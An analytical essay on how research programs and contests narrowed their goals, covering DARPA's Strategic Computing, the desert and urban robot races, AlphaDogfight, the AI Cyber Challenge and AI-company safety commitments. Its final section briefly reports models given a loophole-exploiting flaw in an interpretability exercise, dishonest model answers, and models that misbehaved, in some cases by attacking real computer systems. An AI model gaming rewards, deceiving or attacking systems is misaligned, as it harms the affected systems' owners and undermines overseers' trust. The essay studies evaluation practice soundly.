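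The problems that stopped the project were harder to measure. Lockheed had built separate expert systems for mission planning, tactics, the state of the aircraft and the situation outside, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. The team made progress on this with a "plan and goal graph," which helped the system infer the pilot's intentions and fit its advice to them. But the system could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict the resulting positions. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service.

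The chief engineer and the program manager on the Air Force side published their own account that year. Banks and Lizza (1991) wrote in *Pilot's Associate* that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design" (quoted by the Good Science Project). The missing technology they listed included methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modeling the pilot. They also had no adequate way to check that such a large body of rules was correct, which is important in a machine that gives advice during combat.

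Banks and Lizza did not think this made the program a failure, and neither does the Good Science Project. The program had shown researchers what technology was missing, which was part of the "pull" DARPA wanted. This argument is partly fair, but the 1983 plan also required each application to offer a major increase in defense capability. If a program counts as a success both when it works and when it reveals why it can't, no result would count against it. A sponsor who wants to learn what technology is missing can make that a separate aim and write down beforehand which questions the work should answer.

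The promised speech recognition fared better as a separate component. By 1987, pilots were testing a Texas Instruments recognizer for 200 words of connected speech on F-16 fighters. Pilot's Associate ran from 1986 through 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), which proposes to reuse its technology for people who fly drones from the ground. The Army later sponsored a version for helicopters, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to provide smarts for helicopter program* (1999) describes as one of its largest technology demonstrations. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) presents AlphaMosaic, battle management software that the Air Force was testing that year, as "a new attempt at an old idea."

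### Fleet planning at Pearl Harbor

The 1983 plan for the Navy was just as ambitious. DARPA proposed a system of about 20,000 rules for the commander of a carrier battle group. It would display the whole battle area, suggest what the enemy intended and explain why. It would then propose courses of action, simulate how each might turn out, and write and distribute the operation plan for the one the commander chose. After each phase of the fighting, it would correct its own rules. The plan mentioned the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor only as a place where related opportunities might arise.

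The work at the headquarters became the program's main success, largely because of how the Navy and DARPA organized it. The Navy decided what the software had to do. The developers set up a test room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, with safeguards so that a mistake in the test room could not affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians tried each prototype under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong with it.

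The team planned five expert systems. The first, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), tracked the readiness of ships and helped staff decide which to assign to a task. The developers installed a prototype in June 1986 and demonstrated it in August. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and work that had usually taken the staff 15 hours took 90 minutes.

Those figures are more persuasive than the result of a staged demonstration because the people who supplied the 15-hour baseline did the job themselves. An officer who found FRESH useless could have gone back to the old method. The developers also could not choose easy inputs, because the inputs came from the fleet's daily message traffic.

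The conditions were easier than in a cockpit, though, because headquarters staff didn't need an answer within two seconds and could check a recommendation before acting on it. FRESH also handled the easier part of the original aim, since a navy can ask its own ships how ready they are but has to guess what an enemy admiral intends.

The other four systems were to compare the strength of American and hostile forces, simulate campaigns, draft operation plans and help develop strategy for a whole theater of war. Work on the comparison system began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three was not due to start until 1988. Roland and Shiman conclude that battle management succeeded and gave the Navy two useful expert systems for planning and analysis. The Good Science Project gives a more favorable account, which implies that the Navy kept testing the others until they were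 ready. By Roland and Shiman's count, at most two of the five systems planned for headquarters became working tools.

Carnegie Mellon (CMU) was meanwhile developing the Combat Action Team, a shipboard system for the carrier *Carl Vinson*. It was closer to what DARPA had described in 1983, because it assessed threats to the battle group and recommended responses. The Navy tried it in exercises in May 1986, liked it, and sent an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, although it could not yet operate in real time.

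CMU's researchers had no security clearances to see the real data, so they developed the system with data they invented. Twice a year they gave a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the classified facts, used the system, and removed those facts before returning it. Roland and Shiman consider this far from ideal, and it was for building software. But it had an advantage for testing, because the researchers could not tune the system to the cases it would face, whereas the land vehicle's engineers could after 400 practice runs.

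The Navy program also shows how easily a historian can credit one success to two aims. DARPA wanted commanders to be able to speak to the system and to question it in ordinary English. These are different abilities, because a program can interpret typed questions without recognizing speech. The Good Science Project credits IRUS, the language program at Pearl Harbor, with a speech recognition vocabulary of almost 5,000 words in 1986. But Roland and Shiman describe IRUS as a program for understanding English queries and report that CMU's speech recognizer could handle 250 words that January. They judge that both lines of research met or exceeded DARPA's targets by the end of Strategic Computing, so the mistake is mainly about when speech recognition succeeded, which would have mattered to a manager deciding on funding in 1986.

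### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran its Fifth Generation computer project from 1982 to 1992. The project alarmed American officials, which helped DARPA. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the agency had sold Strategic Computing to Congress "in the hysteria over Japan's Fifth Generation," as Roland and Shiman put it.

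The Japanese planners described computers that could converse in everyday language, understand speech and pictures, translate between languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. These aims had no agreed unit of measurement, but another aim, faster inference, could be measured in logical inferences per second. An inference is a single step of reasoning. If Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, a program with the right rule can infer in one step that Ann is Carl's grandmother.

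Engineers can count such steps, just as speech researchers could count the words in a vocabulary. The project's central institute, ICOT, built a series of machines with many processors working in parallel. The last reached the lower end of the planned speed range. This was an achievement in computer design, but it is weak evidence about the other aims. A machine may apply the grandmother rule millions of times a second and still be unable to determine whether the women in "old men and women" are old. Translating that phrase requires knowledge of the world and the context, which faster inference doesn't supply.

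ICOT did much less work on language and perception. A separate institute took over the large electronic dictionaries that translation would need, and ICOT dropped its work on speech and vision. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, had co-written a 1983 book warning Americans about the project. A decade later he led an American panel that reviewed Japanese work in the field. The panel gave ICOT credit for its parallel machines and their basic software, but found that it had done little to advance knowledge-based systems, which had been the machines' purpose.

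Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, defended the project as basic research and thought outsiders had exaggerated its goals. His defence had some merit, because ICOT's technical work had concentrated on parallel inference from early on and its researchers published widely. But only specialists could follow the narrowing as it happened, and the ministry had been happy to let people who had heard only the announcement be impressed. When the project ended, the ministry gave ICOT's software away to anyone who wanted it. Japanese computer companies had shown little interest, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run similar programs without special hardware.

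### A scorecard for many aims

A program like these needs a score for each aim, and someone has to fix the list of aims before looking at the results.

1. Copy every aim from the founding document, in its original words. Split any sentence that contains two abilities, such as speech and language.
2. Mark each aim as met, changed or dropped. For a changed aim, write the old and new versions side by side.
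3. Date each change, and note who made it and who was told. DARPA's speech program cut its vocabulary target before the work began, with the sponsor's agreement. The same cut in the final year would have meant something quite different.
4. If the published accounts don't settle what happened to an aim, mark it "open" and ask the sponsor.

The table applies this to some of the main aims of the three programs.

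| Program | Aim at the start | Mark | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Handle faults, replan the mission and advise on tactics | Changed: shown in simulation, never in service | March 1988 |
| | Work in real time aboard a combat aircraft | Dropped | About 1991 |
| | Exchange what it learns with other aircraft | Open | – |
| Fleet planning | Track the Navy's own forces and help assign them | Met | 1987 |
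| | Advise a carrier group during operations | Changed: used at sea, but not in real time | 1986 |
| | Simulate outcomes and write operation plans | Open: work due to start in 1988 | – |
| | Infer what the enemy intends | Open | – |
| Fifth Generation | Perform logical inferences at high speed | Met, at the low end of the range | By 1992 |
| | Converse and translate | Changed: dictionaries moved to another institute | During the project |
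| | Understand speech and pictures | Dropped | During the project |

Only two of the ten rows are marked "met," and both describe the aim that was easiest to measure or get data for. The count means little, because splitting the aims differently would change it. The open rows and vague dates are more useful, because a reviewer can use them to decide what to ask about next.

Aims that a program adds later belong on a separate list. By 1987 DARPA had added four applications to Strategic Computing's original three. Roland and Shiman observe that the later applications suited the technology better, because their planners knew more, and that they drew money away from the originals. Suppose a program meets one of its first three aims, then adds four safer ones and meets them all. Its success rate rises from 33 percent to 71 percent, although it still has not met two of its original aims. Later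 additions can still be valuable. Supporters of DART, a program for planning military transport, maintain that its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Even if they are right, the Air Force still did not have a cockpit adviser, which was one of the original aims.

DARPA never published a scorecard of this kind for Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion over eleven years. In a new plan in 1989, its managers removed "machine intelligence" as a separate level of the program and placed it under "software." The agency then quietly narrowed the whole program by turning toward high-performance computing while continuing to use the old budget line. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, noticed the switch in 1993, but Congress did not ask DARPA to account for the original goals.

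Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review after any research program this large. What happened to the funding for their own book suggests why an agency might not volunteer for one. DARPA commissioned the book, but the new head of the computing office decided to withdraw the funding because he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it.

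## Writing contest rules: robot vehicles, simulated air combat and software repair

Strategic Computing's managers could quietly drop an aim because they paid for work as it went along and wrote their own reports on it. A prize contest leaves less room for this, since the organizer publishes the winning conditions in advance and pays only a team that meets them. The rules are therefore the place to look for narrowing. They set out what the organizer will tell the contestants, what it will keep off the course and what counts as finishing.

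### A law about combat vehicles

In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal that by 2015 "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" would be unmanned (quoted in DARPA, 2006). Congress specified "remotely controlled technology" in the same sentence, so a tank that a soldier steered by radio would have counted.

In February 2003 DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, announced the Grand Challenge, a desert race with a $1 million prize for vehicles that drove themselves. The race was harder than the law's goal in one way, because its rules banned remote control. But it required much less in another way, because only one vehicle had to cross one desert once, while the law's goal covered a third of a fleet.

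Congress's goal covered only ground combat vehicles, but Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) reported that Congress wanted a third of all the Defense Department's ground vehicles to be unmanned, which would have included supply trucks and staff cars. A DARPA handout for sponsors, *Congressional Mandate*, kept the word "combat" but cited a section of the Senate's bill instead of the enacted law.

The armed forces missed the goal. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, expected to fall well short. Shyu called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, although the Army had found unmanned vehicles useful for jobs such as neutralizing roadside bombs.

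### The rules and the race of 2004

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* opens with the original aim, which was for future combat vehicles to cross varied terrain "without the benefit of road signs, pre-programmed routes, etc." A few pages later, it describes a CD that DARPA would give every team, listing the points that marked the course, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The race would therefore supply a pre-programmed route, which the combat vehicles were supposed to do without.

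DARPA also promised in the rules that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get over or around every obstruction. The race therefore tested software more than machinery, as DARPA wanted.

One clause worked against narrowing by letting the chief judge change the rules to exclude anyone trying to win without "demonstrating the desired technical achievement in autonomous military behavior." DARPA gave the example of an enormous vehicle that drives in a straight line and crushes whatever is in its way. Such a vehicle might satisfy every numbered rule but provide no useful evidence of progress in autonomy. The clause let the judge exclude it for defeating the purpose of the race. The same power would also have let a judge make the race easier, so the safeguard depended on who the judge was.

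DARPA shortened the course before anyone drove it. According to AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics*, officials first estimated its length at 200 to 250 miles, but the final course ran 142 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. This lowered the average speed needed to finish within the ten-hour limit from 20 to 25 mph to 14.2 mph.

The qualifying standard seems to have dropped as well. Fifteen vehicles started the race, but Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004) report in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* that only their own vehicle qualified under the original specification for the qualifying event. They were on Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, so they had an interest in saying so.

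No vehicle came close to finishing. The Red Team's truck, Sandstorm, went farthest, at 7.4 miles, or 5 percent of the course. It hit three fence posts and a boulder on the way, then ran off the edge of a hairpin bend and got stuck. Three other vehicles passed the five-mile mark. Nagle (2004), who led the rival team Overbot, noted in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* that no vehicle had made it past the first hill.

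No team met the milestone in DARPA's Grand Challenge, and DARPA kept its million dollars. Carnegie Mellon still announced, in *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*, that its team had moved the technology "light years ahead," and DARPA's report to Congress quoted a magazine that called the race "a resounding success." A prize separates the judgment of whether a team met the milestone from the publicity, which the Pilot's Associate contract could not do because it had no written performance target.

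### What the route file supplied

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on October 8, 2005. Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen Touareg called Stanley, won. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), a paper by the car's builders, gives the fullest account of what the route file contained that day.

The file listed the latitude and longitude of 2,935 waypoints over a 132-mile course, or one every 237 feet on average. The corridor around the line joining them was 3 to 30 meters wide, and a vehicle that strayed far outside it risked disqualification. Each stretch had a speed limit between 5 and 50 mph.

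A human driver crossing unfamiliar desert has to decide several things that the file settled wholly or in part:

| The driver must decide | The file supplied | The vehicle still had to |
|---|---|---|
| Which way to go | One corridor from start to finish | Do nothing |
| Where the road runs | Its approximate line and width | Find the drivable part of the corridor |
| How fast to go | A limit for every stretch | Slow down for bends and rough ground |
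| What is in the way | Nothing | Detect rocks, posts and banks of earth, and steer around them |

Thrun and colleagues state that, under the condition in the first row, the vehicles needed no global path planning, and the race was mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed. At every fork in the trail, the vehicles had only one route to follow, which is a branching factor of one in the terms that speech researchers used for grammars.

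DARPA limited what teams could do with this information by giving them the file only two hours before their scheduled start (about three hours in 2004). It also closed the area around the route to teams from the end of July. The engineers of the 1980s land vehicle had rehearsed on the same track 60 times before a demonstration. In the Grand Challenge nobody could practice on the course, so a finish was much better evidence that a vehicle could handle a desert road its builders had never driven.

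Two hours was still enough for a well-staffed team to add its own knowledge to the route. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* describes the Red Team's mobile office near the start, where a staff of 21 waited for the CD, including 13 to edit the route and three to set speeds. Their software laid the course over 1.8 terabytes of satellite photographs, elevation models and laser scans, some of them from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving in the Mojave. It turned each corner into a smooth curve and proposed a safe speed. Each editor then took one segment, moved the path away from cliff edges and marked gates and washouts as places to slow down. At least four people reviewed every part of the route.

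The team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, even set target finishing times of 7.0 hours for Sandstorm and 6.3 hours for the team's second vehicle, H1ghlander, and the software adjusted the speeds to match. Sandstorm took 7.1 hours, but H1ghlander took about 7.3, nearly an hour more than planned. The team's paper, *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005), acknowledged that robots did not yet drive like this without preplanning.

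Many other teams copied the file to their vehicles unchanged. It is hard to judge from outside how far that alone could take a vehicle, as Nagle found. After the 2004 race he praised Team DAD, a two-man operation that had gone six miles using only cameras. He suspected that its software worked out distances from the motion of the camera, which would have been "a major achievement." A year later his own team's presentation, Team Overbot (2005), reported that Team DAD had privately admitted its vehicle was just following the center of the corridor as precisely as possible. This account is secondhand and comes from a competitor. If it is right, the vehicle reached third place by following the route file, and a specialist who had studied the race mistook that for machine vision.

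The trick probably would not have worked on the whole 2005 course. A Touareg is about 1.9 meters wide, which leaves about 55 cm on each side in the narrowest corridors. Stanley's satellite receiver reported errors of 60 cm or more during 4.7 percent of the race, and the corridor did not always match the ground. In Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, a bank of earth reached well into the corridor. Stanley drove an average of 66 cm to the right of the center line there, and its builders suspect that driving along the center line would have been fatal in many places.

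Thrun and colleagues report that calculations made in advance, using DARPA's speed limits and the sharpness of the bends, set Stanley's speed over 68.2 percent of the course. Over the other 31.8 percent, Stanley slowed down in response to its sensors, usually because the ground was rough or steep. Its lasers could measure the ground only 25 meters ahead, too short a distance for fast driving, so a vision program searched camera images for smooth road farther off. Without that program, they estimate, Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes instead of 6 hours and 54 minutes, and Sandstorm might have won.

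Whether the file narrowed the task depends on how the vehicle would be used. A supply convoy on a road that the Army already patrols might have a file marking a safe corridor every 237 feet, and a staff to edit it, but a scout vehicle behind enemy lines can't expect one. DARPA told Congress that it had chosen the 2005 route to represent resupply missions, for which the file was reasonable, but the rules had described a combat vehicle.

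### Comparing the two desert courses

Five vehicles completed the 2005 course. DARPA's report measured progress by distance, from 5 percent of the route to all of it in 19 months, but the two races used different routes.

| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Waypoints | 2,586 | 2,935 |
| Average gap between them | 290 feet | 237 feet |
| Average speed needed to finish in ten hours | 14.2 mph | 13.2 mph |
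| Opening miles | Seven turns in the first three miles, then narrow and steep at the fifth | Flat, dry lake bed |
| Vehicles that finished within ten hours | 0 of 15 | 4 of 23 |

The 2005 course was hard, with more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, tunnels that blocked satellite signals and soft sand beside much of the road. But DARPA had arranged these as "graduated challenges," with Beer Bottle Pass near the end. The order matters when the score is distance. A vehicle that fails at a mountain hairpin scores 5 percent if the hairpin is at mile 7 and over 90 percent if it is at mile 125.

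DARPA also reported that all but one of the 2005 vehicles had beaten the best distance of 2004, about 7 miles, though its own results list a second vehicle at exactly 7. The comparison is weak because the first 7 miles of the 2005 course were among its fastest. Stanley hit its top speed of 38 mph at mile 5.4, and its running average speed peaked at mile 7.0. The first 7 miles of the 2004 course led up into the mountains.

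Stanford's own testing is better evidence of progress. The team measured how far Stanley drove on average before a person had to take over. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. Nobody had to intervene in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, and one run lasted 200 miles. The test sites included the 2004 race course. Improvement on that scale can't come from an easier start, and four of the five finishers drove Beer Bottle Pass on the same day. So the vehicles got much better, though the mileage doesn't show by how much. Running the five finishers over the 2004 course would have shown that, just as IBM ran its 2004 speech recognizer on the previous year's test.

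The time limit was looser than DARPA's stated standard. Its report gives 15 to 20 mph as a realistic military speed, but a vehicle averaging 13.2 mph could have won. The four vehicles that finished in time averaged between 17.5 and 19.1 mph, so the looser limit did no harm. The fifth finisher, a 15-ton truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph and took about 13 hours of driving over two days, so only four of the five finishers met the condition for the prize.

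### What the public heard

Robots in the 2004 race had to find their way between points 290 feet apart, though Route Fifty wrote that they had to "find their own way 142 miles across the desert." After the 2005 race, Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told his university's magazine that "the impossible has been achieved" (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*). In their journal article the next year, Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley, the team's robot, could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. Officials also simplified overtaking. When Stanley caught up with H1ghlander at mile 101.5, they paused H1ghlander so that Stanley could pass it as a stationary obstacle.

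DARPA's report to Congress has both kinds of statement on one page. It says the finishers could be said "to demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at military speeds and distances. Two sentences later, it says that building vehicles able to work safely in all environments, including close to soldiers and in cities, remained a challenge. The narrowing was not hidden, since Congress had this report by March 2006 and the public had been able to read about the route file since April 2003, but a newspaper reader would have had to look for it.

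### The Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA put traffic back into its next contest. In November 2007, 11 robots started a course of about 60 miles on the paved streets of an abandoned Air Force base in California, among cars with human drivers. They had to obey the state's traffic laws, wait their turn at four-way intersections and park. Judges deducted points for violations. Six robots finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the $2 million prize, ahead of Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's entry.

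The closed site left out much of what makes a city hard to drive in:

- there were no pedestrians or cyclists;
- there were no traffic lights;
- nobody drove faster than 30 mph;
- the human drivers were professionals who knew that robots were on the road.

DARPA also made it unnecessary for the robots to read road signs. It gave each team a file describing the whole road network, including the lanes, stop lines and parking spaces. A second file, delivered minutes before the start, listed the checkpoints to visit and the speed limits. Because the first file gave the locations of the stop lines, a robot that drove through a stop sign had failed for some reason other than not seeing the sign.

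The 2007 files still gave robots less help than the 2005 desert file had. The 2005 file contained one route, while the 2007 files contained a map and some destinations. Robots again had to choose between roads at junctions as they drove from one checkpoint to the next, and to find another way if a road was blocked.

DARPA may have made the task easier while teams were preparing. Jones, Buckley and colleagues designed MIT's car to trust its sensors over a map that might be wrong. They write that they built it for the "original" requirement, a road network described by only sparse waypoints. The word "original" suggests that the final network had more waypoints than they had prepared for. If so, the change favored teams that had put less work into finding the road, which is a reason to record the date of every change to a contest's rules and who asked for it. MIT's car came fourth, after colliding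 with Cornell's.

The new test also gave some evidence of how far success in the desert extended. According to Scientific American, Junior used little of the software that had won for Stanley two years earlier. The carryover was mostly in people and equipment. David Hall of Team DAD, whose vehicle had reportedly followed the center line in 2004, later invented a sensor with 64 lasers on a spinning platform. His vehicle went only 26 miles with it in the 2005 race, but seven of the 11 robots in the Urban Challenge carried one.

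### Exact positions in a simulated dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs to fly a simulated F-16 against another at close range. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five rounds against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot who wore a virtual reality headset.

The air combat program received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction at every moment. A human pilot has to get these by looking, often over one shoulder while turning hard, and a pilot who loses sight of the other aircraft usually loses the fight. The program therefore had to work out how to steer into a firing position, but it didn't have to find and track the opponent first, as a pilot must in real combat.

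The scoring also favored the program by allowing shots fired while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, which the program was very good at. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the pilots might collide, a danger that doesn't exist in a simulation, so the human had spent years learning not to make them.

DARPA was open about all of this. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the program, said at the time that the result came with many caveats, and the organizers described the trials as a way to recruit developers for a longer research program. Headlines around the world reported that an AI had beaten a fighter pilot five to nothing. The score was accurate, but the headlines left out that the simulator had given the AI its opponent's position.

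The flight tests that followed restored some of the difficulty. From December 2022, programs developed from this work flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over California with safety pilots aboard. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests how much the simulator differed from a real aircraft. In September 2023 the X-62A flew close-range engagements against an F-16 with a human pilot, and this time the program had to follow the safety rules. DARPA announced these flights in April 2024 but did not disclose who had won. The public can conclude that a program flew a real fighter safely near another one, but has no new score to compare with the five rounds of 2020.

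### Planted flaws and real ones

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, DARPA asked teams to build programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Seven teams reached the final, where DARPA ran their systems on widely used open-source software.

An organizer has to know the right answers to score such a contest, so DARPA planted flaws in the code. The finalists together found 54 of them, or 86 percent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, and repaired 11 of those.

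DARPA reported the two sets of numbers separately, and they support different conclusions. The 86 percent is a success rate because the organizers knew how many flaws they had planted. But they chose which flaws to plant, so the rate applies only to flaws of that kind. It also combines the results of seven systems, so an agency that installed only the winning system should expect a lower rate. The 18 real flaws are better evidence of practical use because nobody planted them for the programs to find. They can't be turned into a rate because no one knows how many other real flaws the programs missed.

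The rules also supplied some knowledge. The software came with small test programs that feed input into particular parts of the code, and a team could prove a flaw existed by making one of these programs crash. In some tasks the system also received a recent change to the code and had to decide whether it had introduced a flaw. Professional maintainers often have both kinds of help, so these conditions are close to real use for well-kept projects. But for an old hospital system that nobody has tested in years, someone would have to write the test programs first.

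As with the two desert courses, the 2024 semifinal and the final are hard to compare. The teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86 percent in the final, but the organizers used different software and different flaws in each round, so the increase reflects both better programs and a changed test. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, so anyone can now test them on new code.

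### Making the task harder in stages

Tether said that DARPA's job was to "take the technical excuse off the table," so that nobody could go on calling the task impossible. The organizers never claimed that a desert race would produce a finished military vehicle. A task that a few teams can barely do brings in newcomers and lets the organizer rank their methods, whereas an impossible one attracts few entrants and gives no way to tell a good approach from a bad one. The organizer can later add back the parts of the task it left out.

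DARPA repeatedly followed one test with a harder one. After the desert races it held a contest in traffic, and after the simulated dogfights it moved to real aircraft. It made the final of its Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, harder after robots did well in the 2013 trials (DARPA, 2014). The approach was also cheap. The 2005 race cost the agency about $7.8 million plus the prize and drew 195 applications, with more than 1,000 people working on the 43 semifinalist teams. The first phase of the 1980s land vehicle had cost over $13 million and employed one main contractor.

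Driverless taxis are the best evidence that the stages led to practical technology. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Thrun. It hired members of both the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, including Chris Urmson, lead author on the Red Team's 2004 report. The project's early cars carried Hall's spinning laser. The project became Waymo, which opened a service without human drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, on streets with pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

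No one can say how much of this the contests caused. Google spent heavily for years, and the neural networks that now recognize pedestrians came from elsewhere in AI research. But the people and the laser are easy to trace to the contests, and by 2002 military-funded research had produced only a few slow prototypes in more than a decade.

Success in a staged test is also a poor guide to how much more time is needed. Thirteen years passed between the Urban Challenge and the Phoenix service, and much of that time went into handling what the closed site had excluded, which continued to cause problems after the service began. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General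 Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the street while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do.

The taxis still depend on supplied knowledge, as their use of remote staff suggests. Waymo maps its service areas in detail before it carries passengers there, much as DARPA handed out a road file in 2007. This doesn't narrow the task for a taxi company, which can supply the same map every day it operates. But an army can't map a battlefield in advance and rely on the roads staying the same. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week are therefore weak evidence that anyone can build the vehicle described in DARPA's 2003 rules, which was supposed to drive without a pre-programmed route.

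## Safety goals that developers want to meet

DARPA wrote the rules for its contests, and other people built the machines that had to satisfy them. An AI company that sets itself a safety goal usually writes the goal, runs the test and announces the result itself. It has much the same reasons to want a pass as DARPA's contractors had, since a pass reassures customers and regulators and a failure can delay a product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grades itself on its whole mission. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lays out "how we define success" and then assesses the company's progress, starting under the heading "The technical problems of AI safety are solved."

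### Goals with a date but no test

In July 2023 OpenAI set out to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. It also wrote that a solution would have to convince other researchers, so people outside the company would judge whether it had met the goal.

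Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI broke up the team. The company said that spreading the work across its research groups would serve its safety goals better. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dropped the team's goal, which was due in July 2027, rather than rewording it to make it easier to meet.

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach, by 2027, the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, as opposed to what it writes. Gülen (2025) reported the essay the next day under the headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

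Someone would have to define almost every word of that goal before judging whether it was met. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Most" requires a count of all the problems in a model, which nobody has. "Reliably" sets no limit on false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, and a detector catches 90 percent of the dishonest answers but flags 1 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 9 of the 10 dishonest ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

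One workable test is to plant flaws, as DARPA did in its cyber contest. Amodei described an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some teams made good use of interpretability tools. With enough planted flaws, such an exercise would give a success rate for finding flaws of those kinds.

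On December 3, 2026, a few weeks before the earliest date the deadline could refer to, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus from "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model had proved difficult, and the team had more urgent work to do. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real computer systems.

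Doctors can detect a disease without understanding the whole body. Catching misbehavior is also closer to what Amodei promised for 2027 than the old research program was, so it would be unfair to call the new direction a retreat from that goal. It does move further from another of his forecasts, a "true 'MRI for AI'" within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools on its live systems, but Lindsey reports that the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, so anyone who declares the 2027 goal met in January will have to explain what "reliably" meant.

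### A security standard changed eight days before use

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. One level, ASL-3, includes a standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The first wording listed the attackers that the protections had to stop, including the company's own employees. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders," a group that included employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect.

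Anthropic treated the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered.

Anthropic changed the wording eight days before the standard took effect, which suggests that it had found out what it could build in time and adjusted the standard to fit. Reasonable arguments support the new wording. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 mainly because a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and few such people work as engineers at an AI company. Stopping a trusted engineer is also much harder than stopping an outside criminal. But these arguments were equally true a year earlier, so they don't explain the timing.

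Anthropic was only partly quiet about the May 14 revision. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the revision, so anyone who compared the two versions could find the difference. But a customer who read only the May 22 announcement would not have known about it.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. An archive, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), keeps the old wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. Few organizations make narrowing this easy to study. These are four of the changes from the first eight months:

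| Goal | First wording | Later wording | Date and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Claude's current constitution | Within 90 days of relevant internal updates | Within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text | July 10, to clarify the language |
| Alignment goal as a whole | Due October 1 | Retired | October 19, to reflect on which goals work best |
| First phase of a trial of extreme security | Due May 15 | Due September 30 | May 5, to put resources into broader security improvements |
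| Proof of which model produced an output | "Provable inference" | "Inference verification" | October 19, because the old name suggested too narrow a method |

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave and why. Suppose Anthropic rewrote it on January 1, trained a model on the new text and deployed that model on June 1. On a natural reading of the first wording, the public version would be due by April 1, while the second wording would give Anthropic until August 30. The second wording is clearer, as Anthropic intended, but also easier to satisfy.

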